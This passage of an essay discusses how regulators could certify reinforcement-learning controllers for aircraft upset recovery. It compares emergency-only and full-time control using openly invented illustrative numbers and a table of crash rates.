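The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, draws the same distinction between "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. In a passage quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, the FAA warns that a learning system may adapt in a way that makes it perform worse and weakens the safety case behind its approval. A frozen upset-recovery policy counts as "learned" AI, even though it learned by trial and error, while the Citation's continuously learning controller counts as "learning" AI.

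One of the roadmap's principles is to use as much existing regulation as possible (FAA, 2024). But the FAA's page on machine learning, *Technical Discipline*, says that traditional design assurance is not enough for such systems. The two positions are compatible if the safety targets stay the same and only the accepted evidence changes. Konatala and colleagues reported in 2024 that no adaptive flight control system had been certified for use in US airspace, so the FAA would have no precedent for approving one.

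To supply the missing method, a joint industry committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working since 2019 on ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for developing aircraft systems that use machine learning. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. The committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027, will identify what the standard leaves out. A company that wanted to certify a policy like Demir and colleagues' would therefore have to negotiate much of the method with the regulator.

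The case for a learned controller could start from a structured safety argument, which breaks a claim such as "the policy recovers safely" into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing method for machine learning to reinforcement learning and applies it to a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a target without hitting anything. That task is very different from recovering a spinning aeroplane, but the method is useful because it requires engineers to state assumptions that a success rate can hide.

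The first approvals will probably be for simpler tasks. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, names runway overrun warnings and detection of other aircraft as likely candidates. Both give pilots information but do not control the aircraft.

### Emergency use against full-time control

A recovery system meant to take over only in an emergency, when the aircraft may be about to crash anyway, can save lives even if it fails fairly often. The danger is that it will take over when nothing is wrong.

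This has already happened with conventional software. MCAS, a program on the Boeing 737 MAX, was supposed to push the nose down only in rare conditions at a high angle of attack. On one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, false readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

The expected number of crashes per flight hour is

(upset rate × chance of a crash in an upset) + (wrong activations per hour × chance that one causes a crash)

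The following numbers are invented for illustration:

- Light aircraft have an upset every 100,000 hours, and airliners every 10 million hours.
- Pilots crash in 10 per cent of upsets, and the learned controller in 2 per cent.
- An automatic trigger activates wrongly once per million hours, and 5 per cent of these activations cause a crash.
- If the pilot has to press a button, this happens in half of all upsets and never by mistake.
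- A full-time controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours of normal flight, and 20 per cent of these mistakes cause a crash.

| Arrangement | Light aircraft: crashes per billion hours | Airliners: crashes per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots alone | 1,000 | 10 |
| Learned recovery, automatic trigger | 250 | 52 |
| Learned recovery, pilot's button | 600 | 6 |
| Full-time learned controller | 2,200 | 2,002 |

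With these numbers, the automatic system prevents three quarters of the crashes in light aircraft but makes airliners about five times as dangerous. The recovery policy and the trigger are the same in both cases, but upsets in airliners are so rare that wrong activations outweigh the benefit. The automatic system would make airliners safer only if the trigger activated wrongly less than once in about 6 million hours. A button pressed by the pilot avoids this problem, but it can't help a pilot who has passed out or has not noticed the upset.

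The full-time controller is worse than pilots alone in both fleets. It recovers from upsets equally well, but it can also make mistakes during all the hours of ordinary flight. The table leaves out a monitor and a backup, which could improve its results.

The amount of evidence required differs even more. In the light aircraft, the automatic system would do better than pilots alone if it crashed in fewer than 9.5 per cent of upsets. About 30 real recoveries without a failure would show that with 95 per cent confidence, or about 210 if engineers wanted separate evidence for each of seven types of upset. A full-time controller's own mistakes would have to cause fewer than 800 crashes per billion hours. Showing that would take nearly 4 million hours of flying without a crash.

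Butler and Finelli calculated that a system would need only 16 days of testing to meet their target if it received one input a month and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because flight controllers usually receive at least ten inputs a second. A recovery controller does too once it is active, but one whole recovery can count as one trial in the statistics.

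The trigger still needs millions of hours of evidence, because it makes decisions throughout every flight. Engineers can collect this evidence without risk by installing the trigger on ordinary aircraft, leaving it disconnected from the controls, and recording each time it would have activated. A thousand airliners flying 3,000 hours a year each would provide 3 million hours annually. To show that wrong activations happen less than once in 6 million hours, the fleet would have to fly for about six years without one.

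Regulators have traditionally asked how much harm a system can do when it fails, and given little credit for the accidents it prevents. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's new concept paper, EASA's draft would lower the required level of assurance by one step for AI that demonstrably makes flying safer, except for the most catastrophic failures. A wrong activation near the ground could well be one of these, so an automatic recovery system for airliners would probably have to meet the full target. With the numbers above, wrong activations would cause 50 crashes per billion hours. That is 50 times the limit for an airliner, but within the limit of one per million hours for the simplest light aeroplanes.
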